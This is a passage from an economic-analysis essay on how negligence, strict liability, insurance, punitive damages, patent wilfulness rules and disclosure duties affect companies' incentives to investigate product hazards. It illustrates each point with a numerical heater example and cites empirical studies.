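| Conditional negligence | The same as true-risk negligence, and whether investigating was worthwhile | 70 | 15 |
| Actual-information negligence | The harm, the care taken, and what the company knew | −30 | 15 |
| *Value to society* | | *70* | *10* |

The table assumes that investigating is free. If the study cost 12, conditional negligence would prevent excessive investigation. The study would not be worthwhile for society, so the court would expect every company to line its tank. A company that left its tank unlined after a reassuring study would have to pay for the damage of 10. The study would then be worth only 10 to the company, so the company would not buy it for 12.

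In the heater example there was no excess investigation because safe heaters do no harm and the new thermostat prevents all the harm from faulty ones, so an informed company leaves no harm for victims to bear. A negligence rule produces too much investigation only when the findings let a company lawfully leave in place some harm that it would otherwise have prevented or paid for. This seems more likely with moderate risks that companies already guard against than with a rare and severe fault that nobody has looked for.

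Kaplow and Shavell also found that people buy too much advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make, under both strict liability and negligence. Suppose a lawyer warns the heater company that a court will wrongly blame its thermostat for 1,000 of damage. The company could avoid the blame by spending 300 on a different thermostat. The warning saves the company 700, but the new thermostat prevents no fires, so society loses 300. Companies may have similar budgets for "risk research" whether they study their legal exposure or their products, but only research on the products is likely to make anyone safer.

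### Hindsight and the knowledge available at the time

Much of the law that applies to a manufacturer's research is negligence law. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey of the theory, courts typically apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, which affect only occasional units, such as a bottled drink with a mouse in it. They mainly apply negligence to design defects, which affect every unit. A laboratory that studies a product before its release is usually looking for design defects, so it matters which version of negligence a court applies.

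In design cases, the choice is often whether a court should judge the product by what people know at the trial or allow a defence that the manufacturer acted reasonably on what was known at the time of sale. Ben-Shahar's earlier article, *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), is about this choice. If we add a fault that no research could find, the heater model can show how each approach affects research before a sale.

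Suppose the 10% chance of a fault consists of a 5% chance of a fault that tests would reveal and a 5% chance of an equally harmful one that only years of use would reveal. If the court uses hindsight, a company that does no research expects to pay 100, as before. A company that does the research expects to pay 15 for new thermostats and 50 for fires it could not have foreseen, a total of 65. The research is therefore worth 35 to the company, the same as its value to society.

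Paying for the undiscoverable fault does not change the incentive to do research, because the company expects to pay that 50 whether it looks or not. No amount of care can guard against an unknowable risk, which is why some people object to hindsight, but the company can still decide whether to sell heaters. If the heaters are worth only 60 in total, all of it profit to the company, selling them does more harm than good, since even a well-researched heater costs 65 in thermostats and fires. Under hindsight, the company would not sell them. With a defence for unknowable risks, it would pay only the 15 and sell them. Shavell first developed the general result in 1980. Under negligence, injurers engage in too much of their activity because they do not pay for the harm that remains after they have taken due care.

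The argument reverses if customers would gain much more from the heaters than the company can charge them, because the 50 might then drive a useful product off the market.

The effect of a defence based on available knowledge depends on what "available" means. If it means what experts in the trade already knew, and nobody has yet discovered the 5% fault, the company owes nothing as long as it does no research. Research would cost it 15 on average in new thermostats, so the information is worth −15. If another laboratory has already published the discovery, the company can't use the defence for that fault, and checking its own thermostats is worth 35 to it again. The defence therefore discourages companies from doing original research, but not from reading what others have published. If there are several heater makers, a finding published by one would end the defence for all the others, so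 each has a reason to prefer that nobody investigates.

Alternatively, "available" could cover whatever a reasonable research programme would have revealed. The company that does no research then pays only for the discoverable fault, and research is worth 35 to it. This would restore the incentive to do pioneering work without making anyone pay for faults that research could not have found. However, the court would have to work out, years later, what a study would have found if someone had done it.

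### Insurance and the gamble of finding out

Americans and their businesses spend billions of dollars a year on liability insurance. If negligence law worked perfectly, careful people would never have to pay damages and would have no obvious reason to buy it. In Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), the two liability rules both give people a reason to take care but distribute risk differently. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that the cautious injurers in that model meet the negligence standard and do not buy insurance.

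Crocker and Doherty (2000) proposed an answer, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe and extend. People who don't know how dangerous their activity is also don't know how much it will cost them to meet the standard of care. They can find out and take the appropriate precautions, or stay ignorant and insure against the consequences. Some cautious people prefer to stay ignorant because finding out which class they belong to is a gamble, which economists call *classification risk*.

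To see this clearly in the heater example, suppose the new thermostat costs 900 instead of 300, so that finding the fault saves society only a little. The company is strictly liable and has a single owner whose wealth is 2,000. She is cautious in a way that economists often assume, in that she would mind losing half her wealth as much as she would like doubling it.

If she does not investigate, she can buy full insurance. The insurer expects to pay 1,000 one time in ten, so in a competitive market it charges 100. Her cost is then 100 whatever happens.

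If she investigates, she has a 90% chance of learning that the thermostat is safe and paying nothing, and a 10% chance of learning that it is faulty. Insurers who know it is faulty would charge 1,000 for cover, so she would pay 900 for new thermostats instead. Her average cost is 90, which is 10 less than the premium of 100 for insuring without investigating. But she is cautious enough that a 10% chance of losing 900 is as bad to her as a certain loss of about 116. She would rather pay 100 for insurance and not know, so the information is worth about −16 to her.

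She chooses not to investigate only because insurance is available. Without it, she would investigate, because remaining ignorant would mean a 10% chance of losing 1,000. That risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of about 134, and investigating would reduce that figure to 116.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle reach the surprising conclusion that the owner's choice is right for society. Under strict liability, the victims receive full compensation whether she investigates or not, and the insurers break even either way. She is the only person whose position changes, so if the information is worth −16 to her, it is worth −16 to everyone together. Investigating would save 10 in thermostats and fire damage, but the worry of the gamble costs her 26. (Bajtelsmit and Thistle count a dollar gained by one person as equal to a dollar lost by another, and they treat the gamble as a cost like any other.)

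The result holds only if the saving is small compared with the gap between good and bad news. At the original price of 300 for the thermostats, the same owner sees investigating as equal to a sure loss of about 32. Remaining insured and not investigating still costs her 100, so the information is worth about 68 to her, nearly as much as to someone indifferent to risk. Insurance therefore discourages research that mainly shows whether a company has been lucky, but has little effect on research that would prevent a lot of harm cheaply.

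A better insurance policy would remove the problem even then. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy in which informed companies of both classes pay the same premium, and those that find a hazard and take the extra care receive a rebate. The insurer in effect covers the cost of fixing the fault as well as the cost of the fires. In the example, the owner would pay a premium of 90 whether or not she found a fault, and would receive a rebate of 900 if she found one and fixed it. Investigating would again be worth 10 to her and to society.

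Companies also have less reason to stay ignorant if insurers cannot tell who has investigated. A company that discovers it is dangerous can then pose as one that never looked, so bad news doesn't automatically raise its premium. In a 2009 paper, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information about how often accidents happen always has a positive value to injurers in this situation. Asking insurance applicants whether they have commissioned any safety studies may therefore make companies less willing to commission them.

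This may matter little for large companies. A loss of 900 is serious for a sole owner whose total wealth is 2,000, but shareholders who each own small parts of hundreds of companies have little reason to worry about a loss of that size. The people who run large companies have more to lose personally, though insurance protects them well. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, who found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also cite evidence that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves. Insured directors and doctors can still face higher premiums at the next annual renewal, so they keep some incentive to be careful.

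Insurance also weakens the claim that negligence leads to too much investigation. Kaplow and Shavell's result applies to uninsured, risk-neutral people. Bajtelsmit and Thistle allow for risk aversion and insurance, and find that information is still worth more to an injurer under complete negligence than under strict liability, but that its value may be negative under both.

### Whether courts can see the search

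One objection to these comparisons is that courts can rarely tell how hard a company looked for hazards. A jury can examine a thermostat, but it is much less likely to learn that a manager informally rejected an engineer's proposal for a six-month test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle acknowledge that complete negligence and actual-information negligence both require the court to determine whether the injurer was informed. Their model assumes that courts do this without error, and they concede that real courts make mistakes, which weaken the incentives.

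Under actual-information negligence, a company may leave a known fault unfixed if its knowledge is difficult to prove. Suppose a company that finds the fault and says nothing has a 20% chance of being caught out at trial. It then sells the faulty heaters, because doing so costs it 200 on average, while new thermostats would cost 300. The information is now worth −20 to the company instead of −30, because it has a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault and would lose an average of 200 if it did. The company is slightly less reluctant to look, but this helps no one because it would not fix the fault. If no one could ever prove knowledge in court, the company would be indifferent to looking, and the victims would bear the losses from every fire.

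A court that tries to judge the search itself faces a different difficulty, choosing the standard. Take the last section's search costs of 50*q*², with thermostats at 300, and suppose a company owes nothing for a fault it misses if it searched as hard as the court requires. If the court requires a 70% chance of detection, which is the best level, the company spends 24.5 on the search and an average of 21 on thermostats, or 45.5 in total. If it falls short, it must pay for the fires and its total cost is at least 75.5, so it does what the court requires.

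However, the company would also comply if the court set the wrong standard. If the court demanded a 90% chance of detection, complying would cost 67.5, which is still less than 75.5, so the company would spend 40.5 on the search instead of 24.5. If the court required only 30%, the company would spend just 4.5, because searching harder would bring it no benefit. The court's figure can therefore raise or lower the company's search effort, and a court is unlikely to have good grounds for choosing between 30% and 90%.

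Strict liability and true-risk negligence can give a company a reason to search for hazards even if the court cannot observe the search. Shavell warns that negligence fails to control conduct that courts cannot observe, such as a driver's glances at the mirror. This warning applies only partly to search effort, because searching helps a company decide what care to take. If the court can see a company's thermostat setting and judges it by the true risk, the company has a reason to find out the true risk, even though nobody will ever check how it did so. A driver who neglects her mirror but is otherwise careful leaves nothing comparable for a court to examine.

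This reply works only if the court can establish the true risk after the event. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume it can, because in their model the size of the damage shows whether the activity was safe or dangerous. In the heater example, an investigator might find the failed thermostat in the ashes. But if a hazard only makes a common illness slightly more common, one victim's injury is very weak evidence about the product, and the best evidence of the true risk may be the study the company chose not to run.

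## When knowing makes the penalty heavier

A company that studies a hazard may create the best evidence against itself. In many American states, a jury can order a company that consciously disregarded a danger to pay punitive damages on top of compensating the victim. A court can award up to triple damages against a firm that knowingly infringed a patent. ConAgra lost its insurance cover because the courts found that the paint maker it inherited actually knew of the danger. Under each of these rules, a firm that knew can pay more than a firm that caused the same harm without knowing.

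Informed firms also fare worse when negligence is judged on actual knowledge, but they pay only for the harm, whereas a knowledge penalty can be several times the cost of the harm.

### A share that rises with knowledge

Suppose again that there is a 10% chance the heaters have a fault, the fault would do $1 million of harm, and a recall would cost $300,000. The company bears a share λ = 0.2 of the harm if it never found the fault. If it found the fault and kept selling, it bears a share λₖ, which can be above 1 because punitive damages can exceed the harm.

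As before, a company that finds the fault and is free to choose will take the cheaper course, but carrying on now costs it λₖ*H* instead of λ*H*. A unit of detection is therefore worth

*p*( λ*H* − min(*K*, λₖ*H*) ).

If knowledge adds nothing to the penalty, λₖ is also 0.2 and detection is worth nothing to the company, as in the working model. If λₖ is 0.5, carrying on would cost 500, so the company voluntarily recalls the heaters for 300. Detection is then worth 0.1 × (200 − 300) = −10, the same loss as under a compulsory recall.

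| Share borne if the company knew, λₖ | What it does if it finds the fault | Value of detection to the company | Value of detection to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Keeps selling | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Keeps selling | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Recalls | −10 | 70 |
| 5 | Recalls | −10 | 70 |

The penalty that makes the company act on a known fault also makes it avoid finding one. A small penalty is the worst case because at λₖ = 0.25, the company would pay to stay ignorant but would still not recall the heaters if it learned of the fault. Once λₖ passes 0.3, the company recalls them, and raising the penalty further makes no difference to it.

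So the common complaint that huge punitive awards discourage companies from doing safety research holds only if a company fears the heavier penalty even when it responds sensibly to what it finds. Suppose that after a recall there is a 5% chance that a jury decides the company acted too late and punishes it as if it had never acted. At a λₖ of 0.5, this adds 25 to the cost of the recall, and detection is worth −12.5. At a λₖ of 5, it adds 250, and detection is worth −35.

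The knowledge penalty does not discourage every company from looking for faults. A company that bears 60% of the harm even when ignorant would recall the product if it found a fault, with or without the penalty, so detection is worth 30 to it however high λₖ is. The penalty also does some good when a company learns of a fault without looking for it, as a duty to recall does.

### Mock jurors and companies that did the sums

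In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs had an internal GM analysis of fuel fires. They said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car and that GM's analysis put the benefit of preventing the deaths at about $2.40. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that economists at the time of the trial typically valued a life at $7 million, about 35 times GM's figure. With the economists' figure, the benefit would have been $77 a car, so GM should have moved the tank.

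A jury had also ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million over the death of a six-year-old boy who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. The trial judge in the GM case later cut that award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeal court overturned the award against Chrysler.

We can't tell from these cases whether the juries were punishing the analysis or the decision that followed it, because each jury saw only one company. Viscusi (2000) separated the two in *Corporate Risk Analysis* with an experiment on 489 jury-eligible adults. Each read one version of a story about a car maker that had declined to change an electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. Participants learned that a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that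 the company had since changed the design. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any, and how much.

In one version the company had done no analysis. In others it had weighed the cost against the lives at risk, valuing each life at either $800,000, based on court awards, or $3 million, the figure the American road-safety regulator then used. Viscusi (2002) then varied how the company presented its analysis in a second study of 206 people, reported in *Punitive Damages*.

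| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

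The company that put the higher value on life paid more. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point that their own award had to exceed.

In the model, if ten families each won $800,000 in compensation and the median punitive award, the company would pay $18 million without an analysis, $43 million after the first kind of analysis and $108 million after the second. The redesign costs $40 million. A company that expected these awards would redesign only if it had done an analysis, so doing one would cost it an extra $22 million.

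Whether the public would gain from the redesign depends on the dollar value placed on a life. At $3 million each, ten lives are worth $30 million, so the redesign costs more than it saves. At the $9.1 million that the Department of Transportation was using by 2015, they are worth $91 million, and the company should have made the change.

Viscusi's accounts differ on whether analysis made punitive awards more frequent. The abstract of the 2000 working paper reports that it did, and Feigenson's 2003 review, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, describes the result the same way. The 2015 summary reports no change in frequency for the $800,000 analysis. The accounts agree that the awards were larger, so that finding is safer to use.

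It is harder to say why the awards were larger. Viscusi attributed the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an accident was once it has happened. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replies that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight alone cannot explain why those who also read about an analysis awarded more. Many people think overlooking a danger is less wrong than calculating that a death would cost less than a repair, and he suggests that such moral views may account for some of the difference. If they do, better explanations to juries may not help much, because jurors already understand what the company did.

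The experiment is poor evidence of how much a real company would pay. Its participants read a short summary and heard no witnesses, and MacCoun argues that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, makes a similar objection to other experiments in a 2002 book to which Viscusi contributed. In one, the trial summary had thirteen sentences, only two of which gave the defendant's side. In another, participants heard no defence argument about the size of the award. Vidmar also notes that Exxon paid for much of the research while appealing against a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

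Viscusi's second study somewhat supports the view that a proper defence would matter. When the company explained why it did such analyses, the median award fell back to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done none. A real defence lawyer would presumably offer at least that explanation.

Real juries also deliberate, and it isn't clear which way that changes the result. In an experiment with more than 500 six-person mock juries, 27% of the juries that awarded money gave at least as much as their harshest member had wanted before deliberating. Vidmar suspects this was because nearly all the evidence favoured the plaintiff. Punitive awards over defective products are also rare. Vidmar and Rose counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998, and about 7% of them, fewer than two a year, concerned defective products.

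Even rare awards can influence what companies write down. In a confidential memo, GM told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "deathtrap" in reports. GM's own 315-page investigation of its faulty ignition switches, which led to recalls in 2014, mentioned no safety studies, of the switch or anything else. Viscusi thinks lawsuits over earlier analyses probably contributed to this, but he concedes that nobody has established the link. GM's engineers did know about the switch, but the memo discouraged staff from recording such knowledge in plain language.

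Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for analyses that follow the government's methods and use its value of life. The company could show such an analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff couldn't introduce it separately. In the model, such protection brings λₖ back down towards λ. That removes the heater company's reason to avoid looking, but gives it no reason to look. It also removes the pressure to recall if the company finds the fault. An analysis wouldn't help its defence either, because a recall that costs 300 and prevents 1,000 of harm passes any reasonable test. The safe harbour is better suited to Viscusi's car maker, whose redesign might not have been worthwhile. Some American states have offered comparable protection to companies' environmental audits.

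### Breach investigations without a written report

Companies that have to investigate can still avoid leaving evidence. After a hacker breaks into a company's computers, the company has to find out how it happened, if only to get the hacker out. But a report saying the company had ignored a known weakness would greatly help customers suing over their stolen data. American law offers a way to keep such a report out of court. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, and the *work-product* rule protects material that lawyers and their agents prepare for litigation. Many companies therefore have an outside lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators.

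In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how this affects the investigation. They conducted 69 interviews, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). The interviewees included lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, also lists insurance brokers and companies' own security teams.

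They found that lawyers organised the response to maximise the chance that a court would treat its results as privileged. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences and limited their direct contact with the client. Some also preferred investigators who had not worked with the client before, because a court might regard a report from the usual contractor as ordinary business. A companion study, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), drew on the same number of interviews, on data about commercial relationships, and on an online workshop to check the findings. It reports that lawyers advised investigators not to write down steps for repairing the damage or produce formal reports, and restricted access to any documents that existed.

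According to the FAIR Institute's summary of the research, *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers also shape routine risk assessments at companies that have not yet had a breach, to avoid leaving a paper trail.

An unwritten finding is less useful to a company than a written one, because engineers without a report to read may repair the wrong thing. Leaving the finding unwritten may still cost the company less. Suppose the heater company bears 60% of future harm and will recall the heaters if it finds the fault. With a written report, the recall costs 300 and removes all the danger, but past victims can use the report to prove that the company knew, which costs it another 250. Without a report, the recall still costs 300 but misses a quarter of the heaters, and the company pays 150 for its share of the harm from the remaining fires. Its total is then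 450 instead of 550. Society is worse off, because the extra fires do 250 of harm, while the payments to past victims would only have transferred money.

The interviews are good evidence that lawyers give this sort of advice, since lawyers were among those interviewed, but much weaker evidence of the damage it does. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without written reports to see which suffered more breaches. Some interviewees also had interests of their own. Investigators may resent taking orders from lawyers, for example, and Schwarcz and colleagues mention the more cynical explanation that confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of the work.

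Lawyers defend the practice by arguing that people investigate more frankly if a court will not read what they write. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's guide, says the aim is to allow candid analysis, not to hide bad facts. Viscusi makes the same argument for a safe harbour, but here the protection already exists, and companies get it by writing less. If the law protected breach reports regardless of who commissioned them, companies could write them in full.

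Schwarcz and colleagues want to strengthen confidentiality but also require companies to collect and share forensic evidence. Without that requirement, stronger confidentiality would make it harder for victims to prove that a company had neglected its defences. Insurers could also insist on written findings. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers make a structured forensic report a condition of settling major claims over AI agents.

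### Patents that engineers do not read

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others using an invention, and in return the owner must publish how the invention works. In the United States, a company must pay damages for ordinary infringement even if it has never heard of the patent. But the Patent Act lets a court increase the damages up to three times, and courts have reserved such increases mainly for *wilful* infringement, which usually requires that the infringer knew of the patent.

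Suppose an engineer's design infringes a patent whose owner has a 10% chance of noticing and suing. Ordinary damages would be 100 and a licence would cost 20. If the engineer's company doesn't know about the patent, it expects to pay 10. If it knows and carries on, damages triple to 300 and its expected payment rises to 30, so it buys the licence for 20 instead. Reading the patent therefore raises its expected cost by 10. Without the extra damages, the company could have read the patent and carried on, still expecting to pay 10.

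Reading patents also creates work. An engineer who searches a database may find dozens that might apply, most of which turn out not to. From 1983, under *Underwater Devices v. Morrison-Knudsen*, a company with notice of a patent, unlike one whose engineers had read nothing, had a duty to take care not to infringe it, which usually meant paying for a legal opinion before going ahead.

The courts have since changed the rule twice. In 2007, in *In re Seagate*, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, abolished the duty of care and required the patent owner to show that the infringer had acted despite an objectively high likelihood of infringing. A company with a plausible defence could then usually escape extra damages, even if its lawyers thought of it only after the lawsuit began. The Supreme Court rejected this test in 2016, in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics*, and told courts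 to judge infringers by what they knew when they acted. Three justices added that knowing about a patent was not enough by itself to justify extra damages. In 2011, Congress had also barred patent owners from using a company's failure to get legal advice to prove wilfulness.

There is good evidence that lawyers warned companies against reading patents. Witnesses told the Federal Trade Commission about this advice at public hearings, and in *To Promote Innovation* (2003) the Commission recommended finding wilfulness only when a company had received written notice or had deliberately copied a patented invention. In *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, Lemley and Tangri (2003) also describe the advice as common and criticise the rule for encouraging it.

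There is less evidence about what engineers do. Moore (2004), in *Empirical Statistics on Willful Patent Infringement*, found that plaintiffs alleged wilfulness in more than 90% of the patent cases she studied, so companies had reason to take the risk seriously. Seaman (2012), in *Willful Patent Infringement and Enhanced Damages After In re Seagate*, reported that courts and juries found wilfulness only about ten percentage points less often after the 2007 decision than before it, so the decision may not have made reading patents much safer. Both studies counted court cases, so neither could measure how many patents engineers left unread.

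Ouellette (2012) surveyed nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* and found that nearly two-thirds had read patents. Evidently, not everyone receives the advice against reading them, or not everyone follows it. Engineers who do ignore patents may also have reasons other than the penalty for wilfulness. Lemley's *Ignoring Patents* (2008) describes companies in computing and electronics that ignore patents because there are too many to check and most owners will never sue. A product with thousands of components might infringe hundreds of patents, and its maker might not read them even if wilfulness carried no penalty.

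### Chosen ignorance in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can isolate the choice not to know from all these other considerations. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the standard design, in which one participant, the "dictator", chooses between $6 and $5 for herself, and her choice also determines whether a stranger gets $1 or $5. When the screen showed that taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $1, 74% of dictators took the $5, which gave the stranger $5 too. In another version, dictators did not know which choice was better for the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% did not click.

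*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could avoid the free information, 40% did so on average, and generous behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. Those who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more likely to act generously than those who received the information without asking, which suggests that more generous participants were more likely to look. Vu and colleagues conclude that many of those who avoided the information wanted an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

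In most of these experiments, no one could punish the dictator. This suggests that some people avoid inconvenient knowledge even when it has no legal consequences, so managers may be more reluctant to look for hazards than the heater model predicts.

*Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) added an observer who could see what the dictator had done, including whether she had chosen to stay ignorant, and could reduce her earnings. Observers punished ignorant dictators less than those who had looked and then chosen the same outcome if it was unfair to the stranger, but more if it was not. People disapproved of the ignorance itself, but they disapproved more of knowingly doing harm.

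The law usually reproduces only half of this result. If the heaters are safe, nobody has an injury to sue over, so no court punishes the company for failing to test them. If they are faulty, a company that didn't test them is treated more leniently than one that knew. In the laboratory, a dictator who stayed ignorant risked some punishment even when things turned out well. To get the same effect with heaters, a regulator would have to penalise companies for failing to test, whether or not there was a fire.

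The comparison with companies has limits. The sums in these experiments are usually small, the dictators act alone, and in Bartling, Engl and Weber's experiment the person punishing them knew for certain that they had refused to look. A jury has to infer a refusal from documents and witnesses, and there may be none when a company decides not to run a test.

### Punishing deliberate ignorance

A natural reply is that courts need not let companies benefit from ignorance they chose. They could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge and apply the same penalty. Suppose they do this with probability *d* when the heater company misses the fault. A missed fault then costs the company λ*H* with probability 1 − *d* and λₖ*H* with probability *d*, so detection is worth

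*p*( (1 − *d*)λ*H* + *d*λₖ*H* − *K* )

whenever λₖ is high enough to make it recall. With λ at 0.2 and λₖ at 0.5, the company gains from a free search if *d* is more than one in three. If λₖ is 1, *d* need only exceed one in eight, and if λₖ is 5, about one in fifty.

A heavy knowledge penalty can therefore encourage search, provided that courts sometimes apply it to companies that refused to look. A company that looks and recalls pays only 300 however high the penalty is, while the expected cost of ignorance rises with the penalty. The penalty can also make companies search too hard. If λₖ is 5 and *d* is one in four, detection is worth 110 to the company but only 70 to society.

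American law treats some ignorance as knowledge, under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he did not find SEB's patent. The Court held that Pentalpha's conduct met the test and so amounted to knowledge.

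The heater company meets neither condition. It thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault, which is not a high probability, and it has taken no steps to avoid the truth beyond not paying for tests. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, so a company that merely should have looked is not wilfully blind. For this company, *d* is close to zero and detection is still worth −10.

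If customers' complaints raised the probability to 80%, the same refusal to test would look much more like Pentalpha's, and the doctrine might well give the company a reason to investigate. But a company that foresees this has a reason not to collect the complaints. It may also avoid cheap preliminary tests, because stopping after one bad result would leave evidence of what it suspected, just as hiring the lawyer made Pentalpha easier to catch.

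## What duties to disclose do to testing

A duty to disclose is milder than a penalty for knowing, because the heater company may keep selling if it tells customers what its tests found. But customers who hear of a fire risk will buy fewer heaters or pay less for them, and a company that expects this may choose not to test. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, starting from an argument that such a duty might be unnecessary.

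### Why silence can give everything away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller without competitors who sells apples in closed boxes. Customers know that he has counted the apples. He is not allowed to lie about the number, but he can leave a box unlabelled. Customers then assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, they take a label that promises at least six apples to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he prints the true number.

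Economists call this *unravelling*. The seller with the best news reveals it, so any seller who stays silent has the second-best news at most. The seller with the second-best news therefore reveals it too, and so on down to the worst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) attributes this version to Milgrom (1981).

A law against lying would be enough if customers knew that every heater maker had tested its heaters, as they know that the apple seller has counted the apples. Every maker with a clean test would advertise it, and customers would assume the worst of the others. But looking for a rare fault in a thermostat costs much more than counting apples, so a maker that says nothing about fires may never have looked.

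### When a silent seller may not have looked

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) uses the example of a house that may have water beneath it. Suppose the house is worth $500,000 if the ground is dry and $200,000 if it is wet, and the two are equally likely. Suppose also that half of all sellers have commissioned a survey, and no law requires them to share it.

Of every four houses for sale, one has a survey showing dry ground, which its owner shows to every buyer. Another is worth 200 because its ground is wet, and its owner hides the survey showing this. The other two have no survey and are worth 350 on average. Buyers can't tell these last three houses apart, so they offer 300 for each, the average of 350, 350 and 200.

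Unravelling stops here. The owner of the wet house gets 300 for a house worth 200 because she can pass for someone who never looked. The owners who never looked also get 300, though their houses are worth 350 on average. They would like to prove that they never looked, but it is hard to prove that a document does not exist.

If a seller may hide a bad result, commissioning a survey is worth 100 to her, because it gives her an even chance of selling for 500 instead of 300. If the law requires her to share any survey she has, commissioning one is worth nothing. Buyers then know that a silent seller has no survey, and they pay her 350. With a survey she would have an even chance of getting 500 or 200, which also averages 350. *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, gives the same comparison in general form. Farrell (1985), in the working paper *Voluntary disclosure*, was among the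 first to observe that sellers have more reason to acquire information when they need not disclose it.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that when testing is free, sellers will test and disclose their results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. When sellers may hide bad results, a free test can't hurt them, so customers assume that every seller has tested. Customers then read silence as concealment, which leads sellers to disclose all their results, a process known as unravelling. When sellers must reveal whatever they find, customers have no reason to read silence this way, and a seller can safely choose not to test. A law meant to inform customers could therefore leave them knowing less than they would without it.

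Matthews and Postlewaite also found that customers are not always better off knowing a product's quality before they buy it. The owner of a reliable camper van, for example, can make good use of spare money for trips. If buyers knew in advance which vans were reliable, they would pay more for them and have less left for travelling, so they might prefer a single price for all vans. If they would mainly need the money to repair a bad van, they would prefer to know which vans were bad and pay less for them.

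### When more testing is a waste

In the housing example so far, the survey only changes who gets the money. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such *foreknowledge* from information that raises the value of the thing sold. Suppose a buyer who knows the ground is wet can spend 200 on drains that add 280 to the house's value. With a survey, a wet house is then worth 280 after paying for the drains, instead of 200. Since half the houses are wet, a survey is worth 40 to society on average.

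If sellers must disclose their surveys, a seller who commissions one gets 500 for a dry house and 280 for a wet one, an average of 390. Without a survey she gets 350. The survey is worth 40 to her, the same as to society, so she will commission it exactly when it costs less than that.

If the seller may stay silent, she hides a survey result that shows wet ground, because she gets 300 by hiding it and only 280 by disclosing it. The buyer does not install drains, since they would not be worth 200 to someone unsure whether the ground is wet. The survey is now worth 100 to the seller, so she commissions it if it costs 60, even though it is worth nothing to society.

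Shavell concludes that sellers acquire too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and that they should be required to disclose it. On this account, a disclosure duty that reduces testing may only prevent wasteful testing.

He reaches a different conclusion about buyers. Suppose a mining company could survey a farm for copper before making an offer. If it had to tell the farmer about any copper it found, the farmer would raise the price by the value of the copper, and the company would gain nothing from the survey it had paid for. Buyers may therefore look for copper only if they are allowed to keep silent about what they find.

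Bar-Gill and Porat point out that Shavell's result for sellers assumes they have all the bargaining power. If the buyer of the house could bargain for half the benefit of the drains, the survey would be worth only 20 to the seller, and she would commission too few surveys even under mandatory disclosure. A manufacturer that charges all its customers one price faces a similar problem, because some of them value the product at more than they pay.

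### The Polinsky and Shavell model

Polinsky and Shavell consider many firms, each selling a different product at its own price. A firm does not initially know *h*, the harm that a unit of its product will do to the person who buys it, but can find out by paying a testing cost, *k*. (In the heater model, *K* was the cost of a recall.) The testing cost varies from firm to firm, and only the firm knows its own. Buyers know how likely different levels of harm are, but not whether a particular firm has tested. They buy if the product is worth at least as much to them as its price plus the harm they expect. Without liability, the firm pays for none of the harm.

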